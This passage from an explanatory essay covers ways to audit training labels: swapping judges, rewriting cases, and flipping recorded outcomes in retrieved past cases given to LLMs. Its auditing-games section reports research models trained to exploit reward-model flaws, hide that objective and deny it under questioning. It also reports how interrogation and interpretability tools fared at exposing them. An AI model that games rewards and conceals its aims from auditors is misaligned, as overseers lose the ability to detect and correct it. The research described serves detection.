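|---|---|
| Trained on the same judge | 84.6 |
| Trained on one of the other 12 judges | 78.5 |
| Trained on a pool of judges with fewer rulings | 79.2 |

With this type of model, the judge's own model beat the pooled one for all 13 judges, and with each of the other two types it did so for nine. This is good evidence that the judges differ, since the pooled model had far more training data. But a model trained on another judge's decisions scores only about six points lower, so most of what these models learned applies to other judges too.

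Part of the six points may not come from the judges. They sat in different courts and years, so they may have seen different kinds of families. Siblings also have separate rulings in the data, and if one child's ruling was in the training set and a sibling's was in the test set, the judge's own model would have had an unfair advantage. A cleaner audit would keep each family's rulings in the same set and swap judges within one court that assigns cases at random.

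Manchanda and colleagues ran a similar test on the bail magistrates. Simple models of one magistrate's decisions were wrong in about 6 percent of that magistrate's cases, but much more often in two colleagues' cases. Models of another magistrate worked about as well on a colleague's cases as on that magistrate's own. Removing hard-to-explain decisions beforehand probably exaggerated these gaps.

For human ratings, the equivalent audit tests the model on raters whose labels it has never seen. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models trained to predict individual raters' labels did not generalize well to new raters, and that adding the new raters' demographic details hardly helped. A developer therefore can't assume that a model fitted to a few raters will represent others of the same age or gender.

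Zambrano notes that the ideal experiment would give several judges the same file, but judges tend to take offense at the idea. A developer can run this experiment with raters.

### Rewriting the case

The auditor can also keep the judge and change the presentation. This means writing two versions of each case that differ only in confidence, fluency or length, and calculating

shift = average of (score for version A − score for version B).

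For the court with a thousand defendants, the auditor would rewrite each file with a hesitant witness so that the witness sounded confident. The model's score would rise from 50 to 84 percent. Rewriting a transcript can't change who committed the crime, so the auditor would not need to know which defendants were guilty.

A shift can be justified, though. Suppose confidence carried some information, and 84 percent of defendants with confident witnesses were guilty, compared with 76 percent of those with hesitant ones. Even the predictions of a model trained on perfect labels would then shift by 8 points, because its input wouldn't show that the confidence came from an auditor. With the same court and four conviction rates, the predictions of a model trained on verdicts would shift by 38 points. An auditor can measure the 38-point shift by editing the testimony, but needs independent evidence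 about guilt to find the 8-point figure.

The auditor can also compare the model with its adjudicators by showing the two versions to separate groups of raters and checking whether their acceptance changes about as much as the model's. If it does, the model probably learned to respond to presentation from its labels. If the model responds but the raters hardly do, the problem is more likely to be in the model or the choice of training cases.

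### Why a clean rewrite is hard

Changing "I think it was him" to "I'm certain it was him" changes the claim. If the witness was unsure, the hesitation is evidence, and deleting it makes the file less accurate. Correcting an asylum applicant's grammar may remove a clue to where the person grew up. Shortening an answer usually removes details, so a rater who likes the shorter version less may be reacting to the lost details rather than the length.

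To check that a rewrite kept the facts fixed, people who don't know the purpose of the audit can list the factual claims in both versions, and the auditor can discard any pair whose lists differ. The auditor can also make hesitant testimony confident and confident testimony hesitant, and use a neutral paraphrase to measure how much rewriting alone changes the score. If a confident rewrite raises the score by 12 points and a neutral one raises it by 5, only about 7 points are due to confidence.

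An auditor can use a language model to write these versions with little effort, but the model may add a plausible detail or drop a qualification. The auditor should check its rewrites at least as carefully as a person's.

### Changing only the recorded outcome

A November 2026 experiment avoided most of these difficulties by changing one word. Companies sometimes show a language model similar past cases, each with its recorded decision, when it decides a new request. Those decisions are verdict labels, which the model reads while deciding instead of during training.

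Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested 65 requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar benefits under nine paraphrased public policies. They chose close calls, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They showed each request with three near-identical past cases and changed only whether the recorded decisions read "approve" or "deny".

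In one request, a guest asked Airbnb for a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts when the request appeared next to three weaker complaints marked "deny", and in all six when the same complaints were marked "approve". Across all the requests, changing the recorded decisions raised its approval rate by 39.1 percentage points.

The researchers ran the same test on three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. They also repeated it with a second set of past cases, which differed from the request only in the detail that made it a close call. The table's last column shows the effect of replacing weak past cases with strong ones from the first set, with no decisions recorded.

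| Model | "Approve" instead of "deny", first set | Same change, second set | Strong cases instead of weak, no decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 |
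| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded decisions. The researchers detected no effect for Opus and Terra, and Sol moved slightly away from the decisions in the second set. An average near zero can hide changes that cancel out, so an auditor should look at individual cases as well as the average. In the second set, "approve" labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

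The effect fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points when DeepSeek was told that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome. It fell only to 29.1 points when DeepSeek was told not to rely on past decisions at all. In a separate test, a keyword search selected the past cases from a store, and reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points toward the reversed decisions.

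The last column shows that the past cases still had an effect after their recorded decisions were removed. Compared with guests who had no water at all, ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience, and DeepSeek denied the refund every time. An auditor who replaced denied cases with approved ones, changing the facts as well as the decisions, would have mixed the effects of the two, which push in opposite directions.

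The 39.1-point figure applies to close calls and would be smaller for requests that the policy clearly settles. Three people judged 40 of the requests and found that the policy did not directly decide 35 of them. Following past decisions can be sensible, since they may show how a company applies a vague rule. But the same cases can't support both answers, and the model was given no evidence that one set of labels was more reliable than the other.

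### Auditing games

In all of these designs, the auditor already suspects a particular weakness. An auditing game tests whether people can find a weakness they have not been told about. Researchers train a model with a known problem, and teams then investigate the model.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave four teams a model trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide this. Three teams identified its hidden objective. The team that failed could only question the model, without access to its internal workings or training data.

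In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, and released it with its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for answers that recommend films, then rewarded answers that exploited them. The model also exploited flaws that the researchers had left out of this second stage, so it had learned something more general than the specific exploits they had rewarded.

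Further training taught the model to deny what it was doing. The researchers then compared two kinds of access:

| Access | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Automated questioning by another model | Almost no admissions, even when the questioner knew the flaws |
| Conversation only | Having the model write the user's side, or describe the assistant from outside | Almost no admissions |
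| Internal activity | Looking for features active during the behavior | One feature active when the model exploited many different flaws |

The unusual prompts in the second row had worked somewhat better in the original game, where 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples revealed information about the flaws. For the internal search, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. The feature they found also responds to chemistry and technology, and they had no teams play the new game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led an investigator to the hidden objective.

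When questioned, the trained model denied having any special reason to recommend films, but it kept adding odd film recommendations. An auditor who suspected this could have asked a hundred questions where a film recommendation made no sense and counted how many answers included one. A model's behavior is better evidence than its explanation, as was also true of the raters who defended an answer they had rejected.

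Real flaws are harder to find than these, because no document lists them and they may not look as strange as chocolate in a salad dressing. Access to the training data would help most, because an auditor could search the ratings for features that winning answers share, then test each feature by rewriting answers.

### Errors that every judge shares

None of these audits would have caught the error in the case of Michael McKelvey, who pleaded guilty after a field test wrongly identified a substance as cocaine. Other Houston defendants were pleading guilty on the same kind of test, so a different judge would probably have accepted his plea too. A plainer police report would still have included the positive result. The label would have looked stable to an auditor who changed the judge or the wording.

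Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that comparing judges with their peers "does not capture systemic departures from ideal behavior". One of their 16 courts granted no asylum claims, so its judges agreed with each other perfectly, whether or not any of their applicants qualified.

A developer who can run only a few independent checks should therefore spend some of them on labels that every judge agrees on and that stay the same under every rewrite. When judges disagree, the developer already knows that at least one of them is wrong.
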